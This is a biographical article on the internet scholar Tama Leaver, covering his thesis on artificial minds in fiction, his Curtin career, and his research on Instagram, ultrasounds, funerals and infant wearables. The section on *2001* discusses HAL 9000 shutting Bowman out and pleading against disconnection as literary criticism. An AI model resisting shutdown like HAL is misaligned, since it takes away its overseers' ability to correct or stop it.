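# Tama Leaver: career, books and research on children's digital lives

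## The doctorate at the University of Western Australia and the book Artificial Culture, 1995 to 2012

Tama Leaver is Professor of Internet Studies at Curtin University in Perth, Western Australia, and a chief investigator in the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child, which means he is one of the researchers responsible for leading the work under the centre's grant. Both titles appear in a late-2025 post in the *Ponderings* section of his website. Internet studies examines how people use the internet and how it shapes culture, identity and society. Professor is the highest academic rank at Australian universities, above associate professor, senior lecturer, lecturer and associate lecturer.

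Leaver trained in history and then in literature and film. In an undated blog post whose contents date it to 2009, he recalled starting at the University of Western Australia, also in Perth, in 1995 as an unsure undergraduate majoring in History. His interest moved to popular culture and media, and he abruptly changed course, graduating with honours in English, Communication and Cultural Studies. He went straight on to a doctorate. He gives no year for this but counts five years of study beforehand, which suggests he began in about 2000.

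Jane Long supervised the doctorate. In the acknowledgements of *Artificialities*, Leaver (2006) credited her with coaxing the thesis out of "a vague idea" and with a large part in his future career. An Australian Postgraduate Award scholarship supported him. The title page is dated January 2006, but the repository record for *Artificialities* (2006) is dated October 11 of that year, probably because of the time examination took.

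As a doctoral student, Leaver tutored, gave guest lectures, and wrote and ran several units (single courses) in English and Cultural Studies, Women's Studies and Communication Studies. In 2006 and 2007 he worked as a higher education developer, teaching postgraduates and new academic staff how to teach. He was happier back in Communication Studies in 2008, where students in his honours unit, iGeneration, made remix videos. He also lists a teaching award from the university but gives no year for it. He was on rolling one-year contracts, and he gave job security as one of the main reasons for accepting a lectureship at Curtin in 2009.

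### The artificial and embodiment

The thesis is a work of literary and film criticism. Leaver did not build or test any AI systems for it, and he discusses scientists mainly as the source of ideas that novelists and directors took up. His research on working systems came much later, with the generative AI of the 2020s. One aside in the thesis is now dated because it treats the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in written conversation, as an unachievable benchmark.

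Leaver starts from the Penguin Concise English Dictionary, which defines the artificial as something that human skill makes and that is not natural. An artificial object is therefore a human product that somehow falls outside the human. This is not a problem for a plastic flower, but it is for artificial intelligence or artificial life, because people have defined themselves partly by intelligence and life. Leaver therefore uses "the artificial" to mean whatever people make and yet use to mark where the human or the natural ends. In each of the five chapters, he puts "artificial" in front of one noun (intelligence, life, space, people, culture) and examines where the boundary lies and how far it can shift.

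The other key term is embodiment, the fact that a mind or identity exists in and through a particular body. That body includes internal tissues and organs as well as a visible surface, and it need not be human. From the second chapter on, Leaver stretches the term to cover fictional beings made only of information, which is the most contestable move in the thesis.

Three earlier writers shaped Leaver's approach. Donna Haraway's "Manifesto for Cyborgs", from the 1980s, gave him the claim that organisms and machines are not fundamentally separate, since people who wear contact lenses and talk on mobile phones are already hybrids of the two. He borrowed the five-chapter plan from Scott Bukatman's *Terminal Identity* (1993), a study of science fiction. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles influenced him most, and he adopted the position of her *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) in a dispute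 about whether a mind needs a body.

The opening chapter sets out that dispute. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines), held that a person is a pattern of information. He reasoned that living tissue replaces itself over a lifetime while the person persists, so the matter cannot be essential, and a sufficiently complex machine could carry the pattern instead. Alan Turing designed his test to exclude the body by showing the interrogator only typed answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec went furthest, imagining in *Mind Children* (1988) a robot surgeon that scans and cuts away a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, until the person runs on a computer.

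Hayles objected that information has meaning only in a context, which includes the body as well as the time, place and culture, so a pattern removed from the body loses the reference points that gave it meaning. She was arguing against the idea that human beings can be reduced to data, and did not claim that artificial intelligences must have bodies. Leaver acknowledges this, then applies her argument to the machines of science fiction cinema.

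### HAL's body

Leaver argues that HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft Discovery in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a body, which is the ship itself. HAL has a voice and several glowing red camera eyes but no humanoid form. Paul Edwards, in a study of computers and Cold War politics, had called it the "perfect representative of disembodied artificial intelligence".

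An interviewer in the film introduces HAL as the brain and central nervous system of the ship, which suggests that the ship is HAL's body. HAL can see throughout the ship, controls its systems and can steer the small pods that work outside it. When a pod attacks the astronaut Frank Poole, Kubrick combines close-ups of HAL's eye on the pod with close-ups of the pod's arms reaching forward, so that the arms look like HAL's limbs. Other shots use a curved image to show HAL's viewpoint, which gives the computer a position in space.

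Kubrick also contrasted HAL with a dull crew. Leaver follows the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who pointed out that the astronauts are bland, similar-looking men with flat dialogue. HAL's voice ranges from curiosity to paranoia. The men also have pale skin and grey flightsuits, while HAL's eyes glow red and yellow and its memory centre is a deep organic red.

David Bowman, the last astronaut alive, then confronts HAL from a pod that he has cut off from its control, and HAL keeps the ship's doors shut. Leaver compares the shot of the ship and pod facing each other in space to two animals vying for dominance in a nature documentary. Bowman forces his way in and begins to disconnect HAL's higher functions. HAL reasons with him, then pleads, then loses its memory and finally slurs a child's song.

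Leaver's main inference from this scene is that HAL stands to lose its body. Bowman threatens only to disconnect HAL from the ship, never to erase its information. If HAL were only a pattern, Leaver reasons, disconnection should not be so terrible, yet HAL reacts like someone about to be beheaded.

The argument from HAL's fear is less decisive than it sounds, because the fear fits both views. Moravec, in a passage that Leaver quotes, identified a person with the pattern *and the process* going on in the head and body, and Bowman stops the process. A mind of the kind Moravec described would therefore have good reason to plead. The reading has to rely instead on the imagery of eyes, limbs and ship. That imagery makes Edwards's word "disembodied" hard to defend, though it doesn't show that an artificial mind could not exist without a body. Leaver's subject is how the film pictures such a mind.

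The rest of the film extends the point from the computer to human beings. A black slab, the Monolith, appears among prehistoric apes just before they discover tools. If it is a machine, then technology helped shape human intelligence from the beginning, and natural people were never cleanly separate from artificial devices. Near the end, Bowman passes through a "stargate", and in one close-up the red and yellow light around his dark pupil makes his eye look very like HAL's. Leaver noticed the resemblance when he first saw the film as a child, and the thesis opens with that memory. Bowman's journey ends with the appearance of the star-child, which Kubrick shows in the colours of HAL's memory centre. The star-child has a new body of flesh, whereas Moravec would have expected a mind freed of its body.

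Leaver finds similar patterns in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *Demon Seed* (1977) and the first three Terminator films. In *Terminator 3* an advanced machine takes over the body of an older one, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, and sends it to kill the man it came to protect. The older machine resists by shutting itself down. Leaver argues that it can do this because its original information took shape together with its body and is more coherent than the intruding commands. He also grants that these films rely on some of the divisions they disturb. In his view, the advanced machine, which takes a female form, seems closer to the flesh largely because the film draws on an old stereotype that ties women to sexuality and nature.

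### Life, space, people and culture

The second chapter covers artificial life, a field that Christopher Langton named at a conference in 1987. Its practitioners write programs that imitate living things, and they treat evolution as the test of success. Leaver begins with the Visible Human Project, in which the US National Library of Medicine turned two corpses into digital models of human anatomy, and then discusses two novels by the Australian writer Greg Egan. *Permutation City* sets digital Copies of human beings against the Lambertians, creatures that evolved inside a computed world. The Copies approach that world as colonists and lose. Leaver attributes the Lambertians' success to embodiment, because their form and way of communicating belong to the place where they arose, whereas the Copies are an improvised patchwork. In *Diaspora*, characters called bridgers gradually alter themselves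 so that different species can keep communicating. Leaver took the bridgers as a model for his own project.

Leaver coined the term "artificial space" for places where living bodies and digital information coexist, drawing on William Gibson's Bridge trilogy. In the trilogy, a girl with severe physical disabilities leads a fuller life in such a space through an online identity, Zona Rosa. Rei Toei, a virtual celebrity, wants a physical body above all else, and nanotechnology eventually gives her many at once. Leaver thought artificial space was the most visible of his five categories in ordinary life, and he pointed to train carriages full of commuters with iPods and mobile phones.

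The fourth chapter, on artificial people, covers both the stories films tell and how studios make them. In the Matrix trilogy, people and programs end a war by accepting that they depend on each other. Gollum, in Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings*, is a hybrid in how he was made, because the character combined the actor Andy Serkis's physical performance with the effects company Weta Digital's digital tools. This is perhaps the strongest example in the thesis, since it concerns something film-makers did and not only something they imagined.

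Leaver discussed artificial culture through the first two Spider-Man films, both released after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He proposed that the films allowed a kind of "artificial mourning", in which audiences could face the loss of the Twin Towers through allegory. The villain of *Spider-Man 2*, Doctor Octopus, has merged with artificially intelligent mechanical limbs. At the climax Spider-Man stops fighting, takes off his mask and persuades him to destroy the fusion generator that threatens New York. Leaver emphasized that Spider-Man succeeds by talking after violence has failed, and that the person he persuades is part man and part machine.

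Leaver concludes from these cases that the artificial undermines the boundary it is supposed to maintain between itself and the human. People draw that boundary, so it moves when they redraw it. In the stories, the machines also depend on bodies, and the people depend on machines. Both sides share embodiment, so bodies do not become obsolete the way Moravec had hoped they would.

Leaver acknowledged that his texts are mostly mainstream Western ones, and that most of their central characters are white men or, like HAL, modelled on Western ideas of masculinity. He also said that meaning is made primarily by viewers, but for practical reasons he studied only the stories and their production, so he has no audience evidence for his claim about mourning. Another problem is how he treats films that don't fit his argument. The 2004 remake of *The Stepford Wives* ends by restoring the status quo and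 ignoring the questions raised by its robot wives. Leaver dismisses it as a failure, which may be fair to the film, but it means he doesn't count a counterexample as evidence against his argument.

### From thesis to book

Several parts of the thesis had already appeared in print. Leaver's *Artificial Culture* research page lists the 2002 chapter "The Discovery of HAL's Body", two articles on Gibson from 2003 and 2004, and a 2004 article in *Comparative Literature Studies* that became the opening of the second chapter. Leaver continued this work after the doctorate with a 2008 chapter on the Cylons, the intelligent machines of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, which the last pages of the thesis had mentioned briefly.

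Routledge published the book, *Artificial Culture: Identity, Technology, and Bodies*, in 2012. Its five parts and eleven chapters stay close to the structure of the 2006 thesis, and several chapters keep section titles word for word. When Leaver announced the book, he named WikiLeaks, the Visible Human Project and "synthespians", or computer-generated actors, as subjects alongside the films and novels. Only WikiLeaks, the organisation that publishes leaked documents, was new, because the thesis had already covered the Visible Human Project and the synthespian Gollum. The other additions were mostly films: the fourth *Terminator*, the third *Spider-Man*, *Wall-E* and *Avatar*.

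The larger change is in the scope of the claim. Leaver's conclusion in 2006 was mainly about what speculative stories reveal. In its description of the book, Routledge states that "today we live in an artificial culture", which is a claim about society at large. But the book still approaches technology through its appearance in popular culture, a method Leaver chose deliberately over looking directly at science and technology, according to Leaver's *Artificial Culture* book page.

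The same page carries excerpts from three reviews. Veronica Hollinger of Trent University, in *Science Fiction Film and Television*, found the book wide-ranging and well researched, and particularly liked its readings of films as films, including its analysis of special effects in *The Lord of the Rings*. Jason W. Ellis, in *Extrapolation*, welcomed the attempt to cover literature and film in a single volume and gave the result measured approval, calling it "a positive step". In *Artificial culture* (2013), a one-page review for *Media International Australia*, Tully Barnett of Flinders University wrote that Leaver "probes productively" at the unstable boundary between technologies and humans. The excerpts contain no objections, but Leaver and the publisher had good reason to choose favourable passages, so this is weak evidence that the reviewers had none.

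The hardback cost $140, and Leaver (2014) admitted in *Artificial Culture out in paperback!* that he was embarrassed by the price. He had not held a launch because he didn't want anyone to feel obliged to buy a copy. Enough libraries bought the hardback for Routledge to publish a $45 paperback in 2014. Leaver gave some of the credit to Hollinger, who was thinking of teaching from the book and had ended her review by asking the publisher for a paperback.

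## Posts, teaching and professional leadership at Curtin University, from 2009

Leaver had been teaching internet studies at Curtin for three years when Routledge published *Artificial Culture* in 2012. Leaver (2009) announced the move in early February 2009, in a blog post called "A New Position & New Beginnings". Job security was one reason for it. Another was that digital culture, only a small part of his teaching at the University of Western Australia, would be his main subject at Curtin. Curtin was also preparing a new course structure for 2010, so he could redesign existing units and plan a group of new ones around digital presence.

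Leaver started with two units, Virtual Communities and Network Culture and the Virtual Society. He expected to teach online far more than he was used to, because the department ran most units both on campus and at a distance, including through Open Universities Australia, which offers Australian universities' courses online. Early on, while redesigning several units around web presence, he found that Curtin's internet filter put warning pages in front of Twitter, Facebook and many blogs, the sites he wanted students to look at. The filter then blocked his own website, but most of the blocking soon stopped.

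### From lecturer to professor

Leaver's author biographies are an unreliable record of his posts. Routledge's undated author page describes him as a professor at the top and as a senior lecturer a few lines below. Dated documents give a clearer sequence, but each shows only that he held a rank by the document's date.

Leaver was still a lecturer on November 23, 2012, when the university issued a media release about his teaching. He signed himself senior lecturer in *New Book*, a message to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), the international scholarly society for internet studies. The message announced a collection published in February 2016, so he was promoted at some point in the three years or so before then, and no dated document narrows this down. By late 2016 he was an associate professor, the rank he gave in *Facebook's accidental 'death' of users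 reminds us to plan for digital death* (Leaver, 2016), an article on what happens to people's accounts after they die. He was therefore probably promoted to that rank during 2016.

Leaver became a professor between early October 2020 and late January 2021. His own publication list, in *Digital Media Platforms and Regulation in Australia*, includes an article of October 2, 2020, which he signed as associate professor. He had the same title a few days later in *Happy birthday Instagram!* (Leaver, Abidin and Highfield, 2020), which marked the app's tenth anniversary. On January 21, 2021, he signed an article as professor. AoIR's page for its 2021 to 2023 committee still lists him as an associate professor, but AoIR almost certainly reused an old biography, since the text is identical to that on its *2019-2021 Executive Committee* page.

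The January article was about the Australian government's plan to make Google and Facebook pay news businesses for content that the platforms linked to or displayed. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, had objected that charging for links would break a basic principle of the web. Leaver agreed, but pointed out that the companies also build previews from headlines, opening lines and photographs, and make their money from the advertising around them. He proposed removing plain links from the draft law while keeping payment for extracts and previews. Platforms could then avoid paying by showing only plain links, but Leaver thought such links mattered too little to their business for this to defeat the law's purpose. Facebook blocked news in Australia four weeks later, on February 18, and Leaver lists thirteen interviews from that day.

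Leaver may have headed the Department of Internet Studies, but no dated document confirms it. Alibris' *Tama Leaver*, an undated bookseller's biography, calls him "Associate Professor and Head of the Department of Internet Studies". The rest of it closely matches the note about him in the 2016 book, so somebody probably updated that note after his promotion. Matthew Allen was head in 2009, according to Curtin University's *Curtin welcomes new media researcher*, and Mike Kent was head by late 2016. Leaver may have served before or after Kent.

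### Teaching and the 2012 award

Leaver's award is most closely associated with Web Communications, a large first-year unit he taught regularly from 2009 to 2014. Leaver says the unit begins with the internet and the World Wide Web, then moves to "Web 2.0", the blogs, wikis, social networks and sharing sites where users contribute material. It ends with a critical look at social media and at individuals as information.

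Some of Leaver's students attended lectures in Perth while others listened to recordings elsewhere. He planned the lectures, activities and assignments for both groups, and used Twitter to help them swap resources and get to know each other. He also encouraged students to publish their work online. One second-year student's video criticising copyright law had drawn more than 100,000 views on YouTube by late 2012, according to Curtin University's *Curtin lecturer receives national award for teaching excellence* (2012).

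On November 19, 2012, in Canberra, Leaver received an Australian Award for University Teaching in humanities and the arts from the federal government's learning and teaching office. The award recognised how he designed his teaching for online and on-campus students together. Leaver told Curtin University that it reflected his belief that online and on-campus teaching are equally important and need the same commitment, time and energy. In a post about the ceremony, he thanked the students whose comments had supported the award and described himself as "one cog in a very complex and well-maintained machine". The award is good evidence that students and assessors valued his teaching, but weaker evidence of how much the online students learned compared with those on campus.

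Leaver used the occasion to argue that the designers of massive open online courses (MOOCs), which were then attracting huge media attention, should learn from existing online education. Universities had been refining good online teaching for more than a decade, he wrote. He made a similar complaint in 2020, when commentators on the pandemic treated a mixture of online and face-to-face teaching as something new. He replied that Internet Studies had taught every unit in its major both ways for more than 15 years, and that students could do well in either. He added that teaching a unit well online takes more time than teaching it in a classroom, although universities allocate workload as if the opposite were true. For the same reason, he said the hurried shift online in 2020 was not a fair test of online learning.

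His later teaching followed his research interests. In 2015 he wrote and ran Web Play, a unit on online games and the use of game mechanics elsewhere in society. From 2016 he returned to Web Media, an upper-level unit on how digital networks have changed older media such as television and photography, and on newer forms such as apps and online video.

Leaver also lists eleven doctorates and one master's degree completed under his supervision between 2012 and 2024. He was the primary supervisor of four of the twelve theses, including Lachlan Howells's doctorate on people who broadcast their video gaming live on Twitch. He was associate supervisor of Kahlia McCausland's 2021 doctorate, "Keep Calm, it's just Vapour", which belonged as much to public health as to internet studies. It combined quantitative and qualitative evidence to study online discussion of e-cigarettes and the views of people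 in Western Australia who used them.

### Three edited books with Curtin colleagues

Leaver studied his own students' use of Facebook before he edited a book about it. Staff in the Internet Communications programme had used Twitter with students for several years but avoided Facebook, which they regarded as the students' own casual space. Students then started Facebook groups for their units. Two students set up the Uni Coffee Shop, a group for anyone studying through Open Universities Australia, and it stayed active after individual units ended.

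In a 2012 conference paper, Leaver described a study of the group based on several months of discussion topics, a survey of members and follow-up interviews, including with the two students who ran it. He argued that student-run groups can be very effective for informal learning, and that the support students give each other can last for a whole degree. Staff could also join in at the students' invitation without having to "friend" them, which many were reluctant to do. But the survey and student interviews covered people who had chosen to join, so they provide little evidence about students who stayed away.

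*An Education in Facebook?*, which Leaver edited with Mike Kent, appeared in May 2014 and was more critical. Leaver describes its subject as what happens when educators teach with a corporate product that universities do not control. Some teachers made Facebook a compulsory part of a course, while elsewhere it was an informal network among students or a tool for recruiting them. The editors treated it as an inevitable part of university life, which left universities to deal with the consequences for privacy, copyright and etiquette. They called their opening chapter "The Revolution That's Already Happening". Other chapters covered particular uses, such as Eve Stirling's on first-year students who relied on a Facebook group for social and academic support. *Introduction Facebook in Education*, written for a journal issue on the site's tenth anniversary, cites the book to support a historical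 point Leaver had also made about MOOCs, that teaching through digital networks is as old as the web.

The next collection, *Social, Casual and Mobile Games*, came out of an Australian Research Council-funded project on online money and fantasy games. Michele Willson led the project, and Leaver was one of its chief investigators. In July 2013 they brought 17 games scholars from Australia and Canada to a one-day meeting at Curtin, and added more contributors through an open call. Bloomsbury Academic published the book in 2016 and made it free to read online.

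Leaver and Willson (2016), in *Social, Casual and Mobile Games*, asked how researchers should understand games and players now that almost anyone with a phone can play. The editors and several contributors argued that the usual division between "hardcore" games, which demand long, dedicated play, and "casual" games, made for short bursts, is inaccurate, and that critics had used it to dismiss the newer games as less serious. People can spend hours on a game designed to be played for a few minutes at a time. Lina Eklund's study of Swedish players found that people can spend about as much time on casual games as on hardcore ones, but distribute it differently. Eklund also suggested that established, mostly male players described casual games as feminine to protect their own claim to expertise. Brendan Keogh proposed comparing games by the kind of attention they require, which would place them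 along a range instead of in two categories.

The book includes criticism of these games as well as defences of them. Kelly Boudreau and Mia Consalvo found that the waiting periods built into Facebook games could help relatives stay in touch, because they did not need to play at the same time. Fanny Ramirez argued that the design of free games that sell extras, such as *Candy Crush Saga*, encourages people to play compulsively and keep paying. In their introduction, Leaver and Willson mentioned that Zynga, the maker of *FarmVille*, had described itself as an analytics company that happened to make games. Zynga used the player data from its games to work out how to get people to spend more.

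Leaver's own chapter explained the success of *Angry Birds* through a "social network market", in which people's choices depend heavily on other people's tastes and recommendations. Players faced thousands of cheap games in nearly identical app stores, so other players' attention was one of the best forms of advertising. Rovio, the Finnish company that made the game, promoted competition on Twitter and Facebook and showed off fans' *Angry Birds* cakes. It was also relaxed about unlicensed merchandise in China and South-East Asia, which it thought raised awareness of the brand. Leaver based the argument on a 2013 talk, in which he said the same model could bring success to other mobile games. That is plausible, but one hit can't establish it, since games that failed may have used the same tactics.

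*Gaming Disability*, which Leaver edited with Katie Ellis and Kent, took much longer to appear. The editors issued their call for chapters in late 2016, and Routledge published the book in 2023. They started from an estimate by Media Access Australia that about 20% of people who played games in 2012 had a disability. But researchers had paid little attention to the relationship between gaming and disability. In the call, which Leaver posted on his website, the editors asked how people with disabilities had taken part in video games, how well current games served them, and what the move to mobile devices and augmented reality might change.

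The editors argued that disability concerns every part of gaming, including games' stories, the design of sound and controls, and the history of who has played. They invited contributions from developers and disability activists as well as academics. They also asked for work on changes that people with disabilities had made to games and devices, treating these people as makers of technology as well as users who need access. The book drew on the expertise of Ellis and Kent, who had written *Disability and New Media* together in 2011, and on Leaver's work on games.

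### The Association of Internet Researchers

Leaver's main professional office outside Curtin was in AoIR, which supports critical and scholarly internet research across disciplines and national borders (Nickels, 2023). Every two years the association elects a vice-president, who then becomes president and afterwards immediate past president. Leaver won the 2019 election, and AoIR lists him as vice-president from 2019 to 2021, president from 2021 to 2023 and immediate past president from 2023 to 2025. Matthew Allen, head of the Curtin department in 2009, had also been AoIR president, from 2005 to 2007.

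As president, Leaver led the executive committee, which makes AoIR's main decisions and is responsible for keeping the association viable. Its nine members worked in six countries. The documents contain much more about who held office than about what the committee decided. The committee's graduate student representative had been helping with AoIR's Translations Project since the beginning of 2021, before Leaver became president. The page that mentions the project also gives the vice-president, Nicholas John, an address on aoir.social, a server in the association's name on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. That page lists Leaver under Twitter, but AoIR's *2023-2025 Executive Committee* page gives him an aoir.social address as well. Neither page connects the project or the server with any decision of Leaver's.

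John's committee was due to take over at the association's general meeting in October 2023.

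## Research on Instagram and on data about infants, 2014 to 2021

Leaver's doctorate dealt with fictional minds that might exist as information without a body. His next long project concerned real people who exist online only as information posted by others, because they are not yet born or have recently died. He called the periods before birth and just after death "the ends of identity". In *The Digital Child*, Leaver lists a talk on the subject at AoIR's 2011 conference in Seattle. The project led to most of his later research on families.

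Tim Highfield joined Leaver for the empirical work. Highfield was a postdoctoral research fellow at Queensland University of Technology and had studied how people discussed politics and television on Twitter. They chose to study Instagram, where users communicate mainly through photographs and short videos.

### The hashtag method

In January 2015, Highfield and Leaver published *A methodology for mapping Instagram hashtags*, which explained their approach. (Its author note lists Leaver as a senior lecturer, so he was promoted to that rank between November 2012 and January 2015.) Researchers had studied Twitter intensively, partly because short public messages are easy to collect and count. They had paid much less attention to Instagram, although it had 200 million monthly users by 2014. Because users of both services add hashtags (searchable words or phrases marked with the # sign), Highfield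 and Leaver adapted tools that Axel Bruns and Jean Burgess had developed for analysing tweets.

The researchers collected posts through Instagram's application programming interface (API), which let outside software request data. A query for a tag returned public posts with their captions, comments, likes, usernames and times, and a location if the user had added one. The API supplied links to the photographs and videos, and Instagram's terms prohibited saving the files on a large scale. The researchers could count posts automatically but had to follow the links to see what the posts showed.

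Comments caused a problem that Twitter researchers did not have. A reply to a tweet is a separate tweet, whereas a comment on Instagram becomes part of the original post. Searching for a tag therefore also returned posts where only a commenter, sometimes a spammer, had used it. Highfield and Leaver kept only posts with the tag in the original caption. They used the totals to find general patterns, then examined a smaller set of posts closely because tags are an unreliable guide to intention. Someone who adds #tired to a photograph is probably just describing it, not trying to group it with other people's #tired photographs.

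The filter also removed posts whose owners had added the tag in a later comment. The API returned nothing from private accounts, and its data often didn't show when a user had copied someone else's picture with a "regramming" app. The search also missed people who posted the same kind of photograph without the tag. A hashtag search separates a post from the rest of the user's account. *Hashtagging depression on Instagram* (McCosker and Gerrard, 2021) addressed this weakness by including the posts immediately before and after each post tagged #depressed.

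Highfield and Leaver thought researchers should consider users' privacy even when posts were public. For its first 18 months, Instagram was available only on Apple devices, so early users had a limited audience. An Android app, web profiles and embedding then exposed the same photographs to many more people, even though the users had not changed their settings. To avoid adding to that exposure, the researchers preferred to report totals and did not share their datasets. They acknowledged that this prevented others from immediately checking their results.

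### Ultrasounds and funerals

Leaver and Highfield tracked #ultrasound and #funeral from March to May 2014. They had also planned to follow #RIP, but it brought in about 15,000 items a day, more than their system could handle.

In *Imagining the Ends of Identity* (2015), Leaver and Highfield counted 11,320 public items tagged #ultrasound, nearly all of them images. They closely examined items from the first Monday of each month and reported their findings for March 3, when users posted 289 images and 7 videos. Seventeen of the images were scans of something other than a foetus, and nine were spam or advertisements. Another 32 showed the occasion of the scan, such as the journey there or a nervous selfie beforehand. A further 32 were collages or staged photographs that made the scan part of a family story, including a nine-panel account of how a couple met and became parents.

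Most worryingly, 72 images, a quarter of the day's total, included identifying text from the ultrasound screen, such as the mother's name, the location or the due date. When the researchers looked at the images two weeks after collecting the data, users had deleted 15 or made them private. Leaver and Highfield suggested that some of these users had reconsidered, though the data can't show why a picture disappeared.

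The one-quarter figure is less reliable than the three-month totals because it comes from a single day, March 3, which seems to have been unusual. Users posted more than twice the month's daily average under both tags that day, and the conference paper does not explain why.

The researchers counted 16,497 items tagged #funeral over the three months, and 407 on March 3. Many showed flowers, wreaths and other conventional images of funerals. Others were jokes, and several showed funerals for pets, mostly goldfish being flushed down the toilet. Just over a third of the images were selfies, and more than half of those showed people smiling in funeral clothes. Leaver and Highfield suggested that these people might be reassuring friends, celebrating the dead person's life or enjoying a reunion with relatives. In *#Funerals and Instagram*, Gibbs, Meese and colleagues (2014) had similarly found that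 most of the images they studied conveyed the user's own emotional circumstances to a wider circle of friends and family.

*Visualising the ends of identity* (Leaver and Highfield, 2016), the full article, appeared online in November 2016 and in a journal issue in 2018. Leaver and Highfield concluded that grief on Instagram was more about personal expressions of loss than collective commemoration, and that the privacy problem with the scans was not apparent in the funeral images. They had continued collecting data until 2016, when Instagram changed its API and "locked us out", as Leaver put it in *Two new articles*, within about two years of their method's publication.

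Leaver argues more broadly that other people always help create a person's online identity. *The Intimate Surveillance of Young Children* (Bruns, 2014) contains notes on a talk in which Leaver described online identity as unfinished and "co-created". Before birth, parents create all of it. A child who later joins social media must deal with the record that already exists. After death, relatives and friends add to a record that the person can no longer correct.

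The ultrasound posts support this argument better than the funeral posts. An ultrasound post starts a record of a particular child, sometimes with a surname and due date. Funeral posts are often about the mourner, and many include little about the person who died. The case for the later period depends more on what happens to dead people's accounts, which Leaver had been writing about since at least 2013. He developed the subject in a 2019 chapter on digital resurrection, whose subtitle, "From Science Fiction to Startups", recalls his doctorate.

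### Intimate surveillance

Leaver next studied information that parents pass on while trying to look after a child, without the awareness of publishing that they have when they post a scan. He uses the term "intimate surveillance" for parents' close, well-meant monitoring of their children, often through apps and devices that send the data to companies. He was using the term in talk titles by February 2014 and developed it in a 2017 article in the journal *Social Media + Society*.

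The article focused on infant wearables, sometimes likened to Fitbits for babies. In *Infancy Online*, their introduction to the special issue that contained the article, Leaver and Nansen (2017) summarised how these devices turn care into company data. A worried or tired parent, who may want only to know that the baby is well, puts the device on the baby. The device records the baby's physical activity, converts the readings into data and shares them through the company's cloud service. The company then combines them with data from other babies to create a commercial resource.

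Leaver argued that marketing overstated what infant wearables could do. Companies hinted at medical use in their advertisements, but sold the devices as a source of "peace of mind" because they had no medical certification. In September 2017 Leaver gave interviews about the Owlet Smart Sock, which measures a sleeping baby's heart rate and oxygen level. News coverage that day included experts' warnings that a new monitor would not reduce the risk of sudden infant death syndrome, so a device like this can give false reassurance.

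Leaver argues that parents with large online followings help make the practice normal. Companies pay these influencers to write about wearables, and the influencers tend to repeat the phrase "peace of mind" to readers who look to them for advice. Monitoring then becomes a sign of responsible parenting, and parents who do without it begin to look irresponsible. In a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Siibak quoted Leaver's phrase "unplugged parenting" to describe going without monitoring, a choice that is becoming less respectable.

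In the same special issue, Veronica Barassi described a similar process during pregnancy. She found that the terms of some pregnancy apps claimed rights to data about both the unborn child and the mother. Some women who miscarried could not easily stop the apps from sending further milestones.

An obvious objection is that monitoring can protect children and help their parents, since an alarm may warn of a dangerous change and an exhausted parent who trusts the device may sleep. These benefits are immediate, whereas the harm from a company storing heart rates may never occur. The lack of certification is also a weaker criticism since 2023, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a later Owlet sock as a medical device, although this did not establish that it prevents sudden infant death.

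The objection is a good reason not to condemn parents who use monitors, and Leaver did not condemn them. He and Nansen wrote that the value of sharing information about infants, including biomedical data, would have to be balanced against the lasting effects of sharing it. But the objection does not justify the companies' use of the data. A sock that sent its readings only to the parents' phone could sound the same alarm, so most of the protection does not require a company to keep and exploit the records.

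Leaver's claim about social pressure needs more evidence. Advertisements and sponsored posts show how companies want parents to think about monitoring, but not how far parents accept that view. Other researchers have studied families directly. *The re-mediating effects of bio-sensing in the context of parental touch practices* (2020) examined how the Owlet sock affected how parents and babies know each other through touch. *When I try to go onto MLG Peppa Pig and you said*, a thesis from Royal Holloway, University of London, examined intimate surveillance through parents' and children's accounts of products that track location, spending and screen time.

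Leaver later extended the idea from devices to toys. He and Catherine Archer wrote a 2021 chapter on Elf on the Shelf, a Christmas toy that supposedly tells Santa whether children have been good. They argued that the toy normalises surveillance, and examined the gendered work of staging it for Instagram.

### *Instagram: Visual Social Media Cultures*

Leaver, Highfield and Crystal Abidin brought together their work on Instagram in *Instagram: Visual Social Media Cultures* (Polity, 2020). By the time the three wrote for *The Conversation*, Highfield had moved to the University of Sheffield and Abidin was a senior research fellow at Curtin, according to Leaver's *visual social media*.

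The book argues that Instagram changed how people communicate, as well as how they take and share photographs. Instagram also changed advertising and the design of places, as museums and restaurants tried to look good in visitors' pictures. The first chapter treats Instagram as a platform, with owners, features and rules. The second is about aesthetics, including the filters and square frames that made early Instagram photographs recognisable. The chapter on ecologies places the app among other apps and services, and the one on economies covers influencers and commerce. The last two thematic chapters cover the cultures users have formed and lifespans, from before birth until after death.

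This plan reflects each author's earlier research. The lifespans chapter continues the project on ultrasounds and funerals. Abidin's studies of influencers, including families who earn money from videos of their daily lives, are most relevant to the economies chapter. Highfield contributed experience of comparing platforms. In a 2016 article on "Instagrammatics", he and Leaver urged researchers to study selfies, GIFs, memes and emoji together with the text around them.

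Rathnayake and Suthers (2023), in *Towards a pluralist approach for examining structures*, cited the book for the term "visual social media" when they explained why hashtags work differently on image-based services. An image can have several meanings, which encourages people to give it several tags, and these tags connect streams of posts on different subjects.

The book's description of the app has become outdated faster than its argument. Instagram launched Reels, its feed of short videos, in August 2020, and short video has since become central to the service. In 2025 Instagram replaced the square thumbnails on users' profiles, the shape most closely associated with the app, with taller rectangles. The book's discussions of influencers, families and mourning depend less on particular features.

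In August 2021 Leaver welcomed Instagram's new privacy settings for young users, but argued that its plan to build an app for children under 13 showed that the company still put profits first. He had made a similar point in 2017 about Facebook's Messenger Kids, which he saw as a way to attract future users and their data. Instagram paused the plan for its app in September 2021 amid concern about children's mental health.

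### Infants, child stars and sharenting

Bjorn Nansen of the University of Melbourne was Leaver's main partner in research on infants. In 2015 they edited "Beginnings", an issue of *M/C Journal*, and in 2017 they edited the special issue "Infancy Online". Nansen also co-wrote the earlier #funeral study. Leaver mostly studied infants as the subjects of other people's posts and devices, while Nansen also studied them as users. In *Infants, interfaces, and intermediation*, Nansen and a co-author examined YouTube videos of babies using iPads, and how parents interpreted and shaped what the babies did.

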